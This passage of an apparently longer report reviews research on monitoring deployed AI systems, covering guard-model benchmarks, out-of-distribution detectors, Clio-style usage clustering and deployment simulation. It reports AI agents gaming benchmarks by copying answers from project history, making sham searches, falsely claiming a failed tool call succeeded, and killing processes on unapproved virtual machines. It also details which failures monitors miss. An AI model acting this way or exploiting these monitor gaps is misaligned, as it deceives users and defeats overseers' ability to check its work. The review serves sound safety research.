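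Chen and colleagues do not compare mature generative AI services with mature conventional ones, or adapted monitors with purpose-built ones. The gap therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar technology and immature services, and the data don't show how large each effect is. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the inherited monitors, which is plausible, but they did not test this explanation.

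Evidence from other companies helps little on this point. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the public incident reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to August 2024. Each company resolved more than 90% of its incidents within ten hours. But the study has no figures on whether a monitor or a person noticed the incidents first, and only about 6% of the reports include a post-mortem.

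### How the incidents ended

Chen and colleagues traced the severe generative AI incidents to infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' misuse of the service (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%). The fixes do not match these causes closely:

| What ended the incident | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc fix | 22.4% | Blocking a user who had bypassed a size limit |
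| Recovery without intervention | 19.7% | Automatic retries |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Returning to an earlier version of the software that runs the model |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% | Allowing requests more time |
| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Adding machines |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% | Rewriting a prompt |
| Code fix | 7.6% | Removing hidden characters from users' requests |

Even if every code fix was for a code bug, engineers must have ended about two-thirds of the incidents caused by bugs another way. Engineers prefer quicker measures, such as a rollback, because writing, testing and releasing new code takes time. Users were then no longer affected, but engineers still had to repair the bugs later.

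Response therefore depends less on the cause of a failure than detection does. A monitor that counts failed calls detects a crash but not a bad answer. A rollback removes either problem if a recent change caused it, as when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. Rollbacks also ended two of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025, although engineers never reproduced one of the two on a model they suspected it had affected.

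Microsoft's response methods worked less well for generative AI, however. Generative AI incidents took longer to mitigate than incidents in other services, about 1.7 times as long on average (the paper also states 1.83, which does not match its own averages), and they took longer for every type of fix. Ad hoc fixes ended 54.7% of incidents in other services, while generative AI teams needed code changes and configuration fixes about three times as often as other teams.

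Poor detection also slowed the response. A monitor's report usually names the failing service and includes diagnostic data. Engineers had to reassign 9.3% of these reports to a different team, compared with 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported.

### Troubleshooting guides

Many alerts also link to a troubleshooting guide, a document that takes the engineer on call through diagnosis and repair. Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents with a guide ended sooner, but they show this only in a chart that gives no numbers. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports that severe incidents across Microsoft's services averaged about 13 hours with a guide and 19 without. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers mitigated incidents about 2.3 times faster when a guide was available.

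These are associations, and they probably overstate how much a guide would help with a new kind of failure. Engineers write guides for problems they have seen before, and those problems may be easier to fix even without a guide. Shetty and colleagues linked about 4,800 guides to incidents over four months. Engineers used nearly half of those guides at least twice, and one of them 184 times. Only 30 of the guides were linked to outages, the most severe class of incident. Users also complained that guides were incomplete, out of date or wrong.

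Some steps in a guide are more general than the guide as a whole. *StepFly* (Mao, Li et al., 2025) reproduces a guide for sudden drops in a service's availability. The engineer first finds the most common error and looks it up in a list of known errors. If it isn't listed, the engineer checks whether it arises in recently changed code and, if so, rolls the change back. Otherwise, the engineer checks whether a service that this one depends on is also failing, and passes the incident to that service's team if it is. If none of this works, the guide ends without a diagnosis and someone has to investigate from scratch.

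The list of known errors doesn't help with a new failure, but the next two checks can work on new errors. Both still start from a measured drop in availability, and a bad answer doesn't cause one.

AI can now do some of this work. Mao and colleagues built an agent that followed real guides successfully about 94% of the time. Writing new guides has proved harder. Unnikrishnan and colleagues generated them from records of past incidents, but none of the 13 engineers who answered a question about adopting one was favourable. The system copies commands only from what engineers have already done, so it cannot supply a procedure for a new kind of failure.

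### Severe incidents in 2025

Two later papers by Microsoft staff analyse the same 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform for running large language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that automatic alerts preceded any customer report in 74% of cases. This is higher than the 61.7% of incidents that monitors reported in the earlier study, but it may not reflect progress, because the earlier figure covers incidents of every severity across many services and the later papers include no conventional services for comparison.

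The later sample also lacks the hardest cases. All 156 incidents produced a web error code, which a conventional monitor can count. Invalid outputs caused only about 3% of them. In one example, malformed speech output made other software fail, which produced the error. The sample therefore can't show whether Microsoft has become better at noticing plausible wrong answers.

The response had become the difficult part of handling outages. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues write in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* that the procedures for restoring these systems were still largely inherited from conventional cloud services. In 48% of the incidents nobody had to change anything, but a person still had to confirm that. Another 28% needed an urgent change to code or configuration. Failures in the software that runs the models caused 94 of the incidents, and 55 of those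 ended without any technical action.

In each month, the median incident lasted between six and eight hours from the start of the failure. The slowest quarter of incidents lasted at least 32 hours in April, 49 in May and 12 in June. The June figure is encouraging because the platform's workload rose by about 27% between April and June, but three months is too short a period to establish a trend.

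Engineers recognised that the platform's front end kept cutting off long requests that the model would eventually have completed, and they changed the system to keep those connections open. Ranganathan and colleagues report that the share of one customer's requests that timed out then fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.01% in May.

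## Classifiers tested on failures they were not trained on

A guard model reads the conversation itself, so in principle it can detect the fluent wrong answers that Microsoft's inherited monitors missed. But guard models learn what to flag from examples of known failures, and it is hard to test how they handle new kinds. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B, a published guard model, correctly judged 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% of prompts written for the study. The gap is difficult to interpret because developers train such models on very large safety datasets, so outsiders can't tell which prompts were really new to the model.

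Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guard models and left several known kinds of failure out of the training data, so they could test the models on those failures. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

### How MOOD works

The team took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and had a language model write replies with a chosen level of harmful intent. Another model scored how harmful each reply was, and the team used the scores to divide 85,164 conversations into safe and unsafe. They then trained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models to predict which group a conversation belonged to.

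Next they assembled seven test sets, each containing one kind of failure that was missing from the training data. Four have unusual prompts, and the other three have familiar prompts but unusual replies. To check that the failures really were missing, they had a judge model search samples of the training data for each one. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

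A guard model gives each conversation x a score S(x), and someone has to decide how high a score must be to raise a flag. Feng and colleagues set the threshold t so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations:

P(S(x) > t) = 0.01, for x drawn from familiar safe conversations.

Recall on each kind of failure is the share of conversations with that failure that score above t. The threshold fixes the false positive rate only for familiar conversations.

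These are the results for a guard model built on the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Kind of failure | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Gives harmful replies like those in the training data | 90.8% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers users towards actions that harm them | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users instead of telling them the truth | 49.9% |
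| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example in a cipher | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans in its written reasoning to do harm without detection | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly takes an action, such as emailing the user's data to someone | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or impossible action succeeded | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 0.0% |

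The paper gives an average recall of 38.8%, but that average includes the familiar failures. The seven unseen kinds alone average 31.3%.

The differences between them are more informative than either average. The guard model did best on failures where an assistant gives bad advice in an ordinary chat, which resemble its training data. Controlling behaviour may not have been entirely new to it, since the judge model found matches in 7.8% of the training conversations it checked, by far the highest share of the seven.

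The guard model missed almost all harm that lay in an action or in code. In one test conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool call returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready, a lie that a person would spot immediately. Feng and colleagues explain that tool calls in the training data had always succeeded and been labelled safe, so the guard model learned to treat tool calls as safe. This was false in the new situation, and therefore worse than having learned nothing about tool calls.

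### Detecting the unfamiliar

Feng and colleagues then added detectors that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not it looks harmful. These detectors are meant to let a developer who cannot list every failure at least notice when something unusual is happening.

One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The team trained a model to predict safe conversations token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). If a conversation has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, perplexity in its usual form is

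exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity should be low for familiar, safe conversations and high for strange ones.

The other detector works on activations, the numbers inside the guard model as it processes a text. The team recorded the activations for safe training conversations at the last token, and calculated their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The score for a new conversation with activations x is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) writes as

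√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For a single number, the formula would give its distance from the average in standard deviations. With thousands of numbers, the formula also gives less weight to directions in which safe conversations differ a lot from one another.

To combine the two kinds of monitor, the team added their scores:

S_combined = S_guard + λ · S_detector.

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar failures. They did not use any of the unseen failures to set it, because doing so would have spoiled the test.

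| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall, familiar failures included | Average recall on the seven unseen kinds | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The detectors improved recall modestly, mostly on failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. Mahalanobis distance raised recall on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 64.7% and on scheming from 37.1% to 47.7%. These two failure types account for about three-fifths of the total gain. Recall rose only from zero to 1.8% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 2.7% on missing tools.

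A detector of unfamiliar conversations can miss unfamiliar failures, partly because perplexity is an average over the whole conversation. Flattery fills a reply with unusual words, but a dishonest tool call may contain only a few, which have little effect on the average. Activations have a different limitation, because the guard model was trained only to separate safe from unsafe. When the team plotted the activations of familiar conversations, most lay along a single line between the two, and many new failures landed on or near that line. A model can lose distinctions that made no difference in its training, and a detector that reads its activations cannot recover them.

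The team also tried five guard models together, hoping they would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. The models didn't disagree much, and average recall fell slightly, to 37.1%.

### What the extra flags cost

The last column of the table shows the main drawback, which is false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. The team machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, and the monitor using Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them. Its threshold kept false alarms to 1% of familiar safe conversations but did not limit them once users started doing something different.

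When the team added only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the share flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on failures stayed at 44.8%.

To see what this could mean for the people who review flags, suppose a service handles a million conversations. Of these, 100 contain a new kind of failure, 20,000 come from a new but harmless kind of use, and the remaining 979,900 are familiar and harmless. Assume the monitors catch the new failure at their average rate for MOOD's seven unseen kinds, and flag the new harmless use as often as they flagged Swahili.

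| Monitor | Failures caught | Familiar harmless conversations flagged | New harmless conversations flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 31 | 9,799 | 0 | 9,830 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 38 | 9,799 | 19,680 | 29,517 |
| After 20 harmless examples | 38 | 9,799 | 1,520 | 11,357 |

At first the detector triples the reviewers' work and finds seven more failures, with about 2,800 extra flags for each. After the 20 examples, there are about 220 extra flags for each additional failure.

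Lowering the guard model's threshold is a simpler way to find more failures. At a false positive rate of 2%, its average recall in MOOD was 44.1% with familiar failures included, which implies 36% or 37% on the unseen kinds. In the example, it would catch 36 or 37 failures with roughly 19,600 flags, if it still flagged none of the new harmless use. That is a better trade-off than the detector offers before it is given the 20 examples, but a worse one than it offers afterwards. The detector is therefore worth having only if someone keeps updating it to recognize new kinds of harmless use.

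The averages also combine results that vary widely by type of failure. Of 100 jailbreaks, the guard model alone would catch 46, and adding the detector would raise that to 65. Of 100 cases of insecure code, the guard model alone would catch none, and adding the detector would raise that to two.

A flag is useful only if someone looks at it, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that people review only part of what developers' monitors flag during training. It also reports that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring and occasionally updates its filters without checking the effect on recall. A team in that position could add a detector without knowing whether it caught anything more.

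Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, are much more optimistic about detectors of this kind. They trained one on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful examples, and report steady performance in more than 14 languages. On one test of offensive language, their detector could catch 95% of the harmful texts while flagging 2% of the safe ones, compared with 75% for the best rival. But they drew the harmful texts from each benchmark and the safe ones from their own reserved sample of safe prompts, so a detector that flagged every text in a foreign language would also do well on the multilingual tests. Their results therefore don't show whether the detector avoids flagging harmless foreign conversations, which is what the Swahili test measures.

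Developers can also monitor the overall distribution of a classifier's scores and raise an alarm when it shifts, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes. This could reveal the 20,000 conversations of a new kind if they change the scores, but probably not 100 failures in a million. The paper also tests correcting the classifier automatically after an alarm, and reports that the correction often fails.

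### More varied training

Production guard models learn from many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains. A model trained on enough kinds of failure may recognise harm in general, in which case MOOD would exaggerate the problem.

Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven held-out failures to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh, with each failure left out in turn. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, average recall on the failure left out rose from 31.3% to 51.8%, a much bigger improvement than any detector produced.

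Some of this comes from overlap, though, because the two kinds of tool deception are similar enough that training on one helps with the other. To account for this, the team also trained separate guard models, each with one failure added to its training data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. If training on varied failures helps a model generalize, a single model trained on all six failures should do better than the six separate models combined.

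| Failure left out of training | Original guard model | Any of six specialists | One model trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

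The single model did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls, and about the same or worse on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety in the training data helps with some failures but is not reliable. Their comparison is slightly unfair to the single model, because six specialists that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. Even so, insecure code went almost entirely undetected, whatever else was in the training data.

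A small model can learn to detect insecure code when it is trained on examples. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used examples from the same source, a set of programming tasks that other researchers had paired with insecure solutions. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small general model, missed 59% of the misbehaviour in code that broke safety rules or permissions. After training on that kind of failure, it missed none, with a false positive rate of 3%.

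The training did not help the monitor detect specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task. In some test cases, the prompt mentions that the system will accept the model's own report of whether its code passed the tests. The untrained monitor missed 49% of gaming in code. The monitor trained on safety violations in code missed 86%, and one trained on the full set of 153,581 examples, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour, missed 70%.

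It would be easy to conclude that training made the monitor worse at recognising new failures, but the miss rates leave out the false alarms. Unlike MOOD, AutoMonitor-Bench does not hold these constant. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model twice the size and published both rates:

| Qwen3-8B on specification gaming in code | Gaming flagged | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|
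| Untrained | 56.7% | 46.6% |
| Trained on the full set | 22.1% | 0.7% |

The untrained model did little better than chance, since it also flagged nearly half of the honest work. The trained model missed more gaming, but its flags were far more likely to be right. It would therefore be more useful to a company with few reviewers and rare failures. It would still miss almost four in five cases, and people looking at its excellent results on familiar failures would have no reason to suspect this.

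### Larger models

Larger guard models caught more unseen failures in MOOD, but even the largest missed most of them. Average recall on these failures rose from 21.4% for the Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to 32.9% for the one with 27 billion. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 21.5% at 1.5 billion parameters to 28.5% at 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest Qwen model raised its recall to 29.9%, slightly more than making the model twenty times larger did. None of the six guard models caught any insecure code.

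The largest of these is still far smaller than the models that leading companies sell, so the trend may not hold for those. General-purpose models miss less. In AutoMonitor-Bench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 15% of misbehaviour with no special training, but it also flagged 36% of the harmless responses. When the researchers asked it to quote evidence for its verdicts, misses fell to 7% and false alarms rose to 58%. Across the 22 models that Yang and colleagues compared, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The harmless responses answer the same requests as the harmful ones, which makes them harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary conversations. False-alarm rates would therefore probably be lower in real use, but they would have to be far lower for the monitors to be practical.

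Newer models are even better at finding what researchers ask them to find. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports that in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the group of messages that the researchers had planted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 conversations that it answered, but it refused the other 741, so using it as a monitor would leave about three in ten of these conversations unchecked. Both models were much weaker at predicting whether the AI agent in the conversation had gone on to act. Within the harmful conversations alone, their predictions were close to chance.

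That experiment does not test unseen kinds of failure, because the monitors were set up to look for the failures being tested. A fair test would be difficult at this scale because it would require retraining a frontier model with chosen failures left out of its training data. The largest models may have mostly solved the problem, but neither benchmark can confirm it.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train the monitored model instead, so that it writes reasoning that is more informative for monitoring tasks nobody specified in advance.

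### Guard models that read a written policy

Most guard models learn a fixed list of harms. Some newer ones receive a written policy along with each conversation and judge the conversation against it. A developer who discovers a new kind of harm can add a rule to the policy in minutes, without retraining the model.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, tested several guard models on two collections of conversations and rules. They built one of them, AdaptiveSafety, alongside their own model, AdaGuard. The other, DynaBench, comes from the developers of a rival, DynaGuard. The false positive rates here follow from the accuracy and recall that they report:

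| Guard model | AdaptiveSafety: recall | AdaptiveSafety: false positives | DynaBench: recall | DynaBench: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (fixed list) | 26% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| DynaGuard-8B (reads policy) | 73% | 45% | 69% | 9% |
| AdaGuard-8B (reads policy) | 82% | 3% | 75% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 (general model given the policy) | 94% | 42% | 75% | 9% |

The fixed-list model did badly because many of the rules concern things that are not on its list. The models that read the policy caught most violations, even of rules that another team had written. But each of the specialised models raised far more false alarms on the other team's rules than on its own. AdaGuard's false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 21%, and DynaGuard's from 9% to 45%. Feng, Ding and colleagues say that the comparison does not establish transfer to entirely new policies.

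Other results from 2026 broadly agree. *SafePro* (2026) tests AI agents on professional work. It found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, given a custom policy, did much better than Qwen3Guard, but general models acting as judges did better than both. For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that larger models adapt better to a changed policy, but that size alone is not enough.

MOOD found less encouraging results when it gave ordinary instruction-following models a written constitution and had them score conversations against it. Average recall was 18.2% with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, less than half that of the trained guard model, and zero with the other five models. The models sometimes gave safe conversations very bad scores, so keeping false alarms at 1% required an extreme threshold. This is weak evidence against guard models that developers have trained to read policies,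 because the models tested here had no safety training. The Gemma model did catch 14.7% of hidden tool calls, five times as many as the trained guard model, so a written rule apparently helped where examples were missing.

These models may not actually follow the policy they are given. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to safe, as it should. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model with no guard training, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Changing only the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

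Li and colleagues treat this as a defect, and it is one for a company that wants to permit something, but it might help with unexpected failures. A guard model that follows its policy perfectly will let through any failure the policy leaves out, while one that partly ignores the policy and relies on a general sense of what is harmful might catch it. The more closely a monitor follows its policy, the more it depends on the foresight of whoever wrote it. Broad rules, such as a ban on deceiving the user, would cover more unexpected failures, but they would leave more to the model's judgement and probably produce more false alarms.

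It is also unclear whether reading the policy is what makes a guard model generalize. On a test of web agents that was new to all the models, Li and colleagues' policy-reading model scored 77.9 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. GuardReasoner-8B, which reasons before answering but which they class as a fixed-list model, scored 77.6. Another fixed-list model, ShieldGemma-9B, scored 34.7, and GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 87.8.

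### Closing a gap after someone finds it

If training on examples works this well, a developer can recover quickly from a failure that the guard model missed, provided that somebody notices it. Sangfor Technologies, which sells a guard model to businesses, has built its process around such retraining. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work there, report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that the company can retrain its guard model against a new threat within 16 to 24 hours of staff confirming it. This takes about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. Language models write about 4,000 examples of the new threat and of similar but harmless requests, and another round of checks focuses the training on what the current guard model gets wrong. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

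Sangfor also detects unfamiliar conversations by measuring how far each one lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. To limit reviewers' work, it passes on only groups of at least 30 similar conversations. Staff then decide whether a group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use, or noise. Reviewing groups takes far less work than reviewing 19,680 Swahili conversations one at a time, but staff will not see a failure by this route if it has happened fewer than 30 times.

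Sangfor usually learns of gaps from its staff and customers rather than from the detector. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques from clients, security forums, research papers and their own attacks, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of these techniques unreliable. The company learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices the guard model letting through requests for help with gambling.

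## Searching real usage without a list of harms

Sangfor groups only the conversations that look unlike its training data, whereas Anthropic's Clio groups a whole sample of conversations with its Claude models. Staff can then see what people are doing before they decide whether any of it is harmful. Clio supplements the company's real-time classifiers, each of which, according to Anthropic, is designed to detect a specific kind of violation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool as a way to discover "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody had thought to look for.

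### How Clio works

Clio first extracts several attributes, or facets, from each conversation. A program counts the turns, for example, while a Claude model summarises what the user asked for. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into k groups. In its standard form, it looks for the k centres that minimise

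Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and c(i) is the centre nearest to it. Analysts choose k, which can run into the thousands.

Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group, gives the group a title and description, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. In the paper's costing example, processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 and produces 1,000 groups, arranged under 100 broader groups and then ten top-level ones. Analysts browse the result as a tree or a map, and can sort or colour the groups by attributes such as how fast they are growing or how often Claude refused.

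For general research, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts, and analysts see only the descriptions. Safety searches drop the minimum group size, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

### What Clio found

Clio's best-known discovery dates from late September 2024, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the system. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts formed an isolated "island" on Clio's map, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*. Investigators concluded that this was a coordinated spam operation and removed the accounts. Clio also exposed a network that used one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues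 do not say how many accounts were involved in each case.

Platformer reports that Anthropic already had keyword lists and classifiers for spam, but these tools had missed spam that was visible only across many accounts. Clio therefore caught a new form of a known harm, which is useful but falls short of finding "unknown unknowns."

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer, and staff searched a large sample of that version's conversations for problems that testing had missed. In the months before the US election, Claude picked out conversations about American politics, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups. Both searches led Anthropic to act against accounts. However, most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules already banned, such as writing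 campaign material. Tamkin and colleagues don't name any previously unlisted harm that either search found.

Clio also exposed errors in existing classifiers. Claude rated conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the team compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged it. The measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the team examined groups where the two differed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, and 60% in one about extremely sexual and violent novels. They also wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

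This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. If Claude and the classifiers both missed a harmful group, their results would match and nobody would investigate.

### How Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy

| Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the summaries accurate? | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% |
| Do conversations belong in their groups? | 5,904 assignments to 183 groups | About 97% |
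| Does Claude rank conversations by harm as people do? | The same 200 conversations | Rank correlation of 0.84 |
| Can Clio recover known topics? | 19,476 invented conversations on 20 ordinary topics, in 15 languages | 94% |
| Can it do so for harmful topics? | 19,488 invented conversations on 18 topics | 84% |

In the last two tests, the researchers gave Clio the correct list of broad topics and checked whether it filed each conversation under the right one. Good scores show that Clio can describe a mixture of known topics. To test discovery, someone would have to plant an unfamiliar harm in a large sample and see whether analysts noticed it without being told about it.

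Most of the categories Clio created on its own were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a group about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. An analyst could easily overlook a harm under a title like that.

Rare failures are even harder to find, because k-means puts every conversation in some group, however badly it fits. Groups in the costing example average 100 conversations, so if five conversations in the sample showed a new failure, they would probably end up in a group whose title described the other 95. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

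### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic built a different tool for examining individual users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers, and one click doesn't show which.

A single interaction may include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, so a model summarises each one in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, and the model uses them to write a report on the user's overall activity. In the report, it assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions. A reviewer who agrees that the user may be breaking the rules then reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

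This method does start from a list of harms, but the instructions also tell the model to flag anything overtly harmful that the list leaves out. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. These attempts probably came from people testing the system, since the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues report from anyone other than known testers was a little advertising spam on online marketplaces. The example shows that a model can recognise an obvious danger without being told about it, but it is weaker evidence that a model can recognise harms that look innocent.

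Staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. They also measured precision and recall for the reports on users, but the post gives no figures. Recall would be hard to interpret anyway, because reviewers read the underlying interactions only if the model's report looked suspicious. If a report left out the harmful part of someone's activity, they would have had no reason to look further.

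### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also use real usage to design tests for a new model. Deep Ganguli, who led the Anthropic team behind Clio, told Platformer that developers could base safety evaluations on real usage instead of on past and theorised harms. According to an online index to the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview (entry *Clio*), Anthropic drew on Clio's groups for 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's preferences.

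OpenAI's deployment simulation reruns actual conversations, building on what its researchers called production evaluations. The company studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. The only new kind it reports is calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 made sham web searches.

After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* treats this as consistent with its prediction that no new misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of traffic. A misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the calculation assumes that the audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is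 that the audit identified one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, in retrospect.

The simulation also badly underestimated calculator hacking after OpenAI knew about it. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a closer forecast. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service. An error that large could hide a new behaviour, since 200,000 simulated replies would contain three or four examples instead of about 70.

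Most forecasts were much better, and OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming that rates would not change. It was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error than that assumption in eight of 11 such categories.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For its coding agents, OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code. A judge model shown a real run and a simulated one picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance.

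OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a failure found in a simulation of this kind. A user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. A person reading the log would recognise this as serious even if no list of harms had included it.

### Failures that look like routine work

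Other failures look ordinary until someone explains them. On SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, some AI agents looked up the correct answer in a project's saved history. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the loophole.

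Their tool, Hodoscope, looks for behaviour that is unusually common in one group of runs, such as those by a particular model. It breaks each run into single actions, has a model summarise them without the details of the project, and places the summaries on a two-dimensional map. For each group g, it estimates how densely the group's actions cluster around each point p, and subtracts the average for the other K − 1 groups:

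Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p), summed over the other groups h.

A person then inspects the points where the difference is large. On Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code its designers removed, MiniMax-M2.5's map showed a distinctive cluster of actions that searched the project's history. The designers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points.

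This is the best evidence that an open-ended search can find a failure nobody was looking for in that place. The trick was already known from SWE-bench, but people had failed to predict where else it would happen. Hodoscope also saves reviewers work. In three sets of runs, someone following its ranking would reach a confirmed case within about four actions on average, compared with between six and 91 when choosing actions at random.

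However, the misbehaviour in those sets was not very rare, making up 2.0% of actions in one and 1.1% in another. Zhong and colleagues warn that a failure in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and that Hodoscope loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally.

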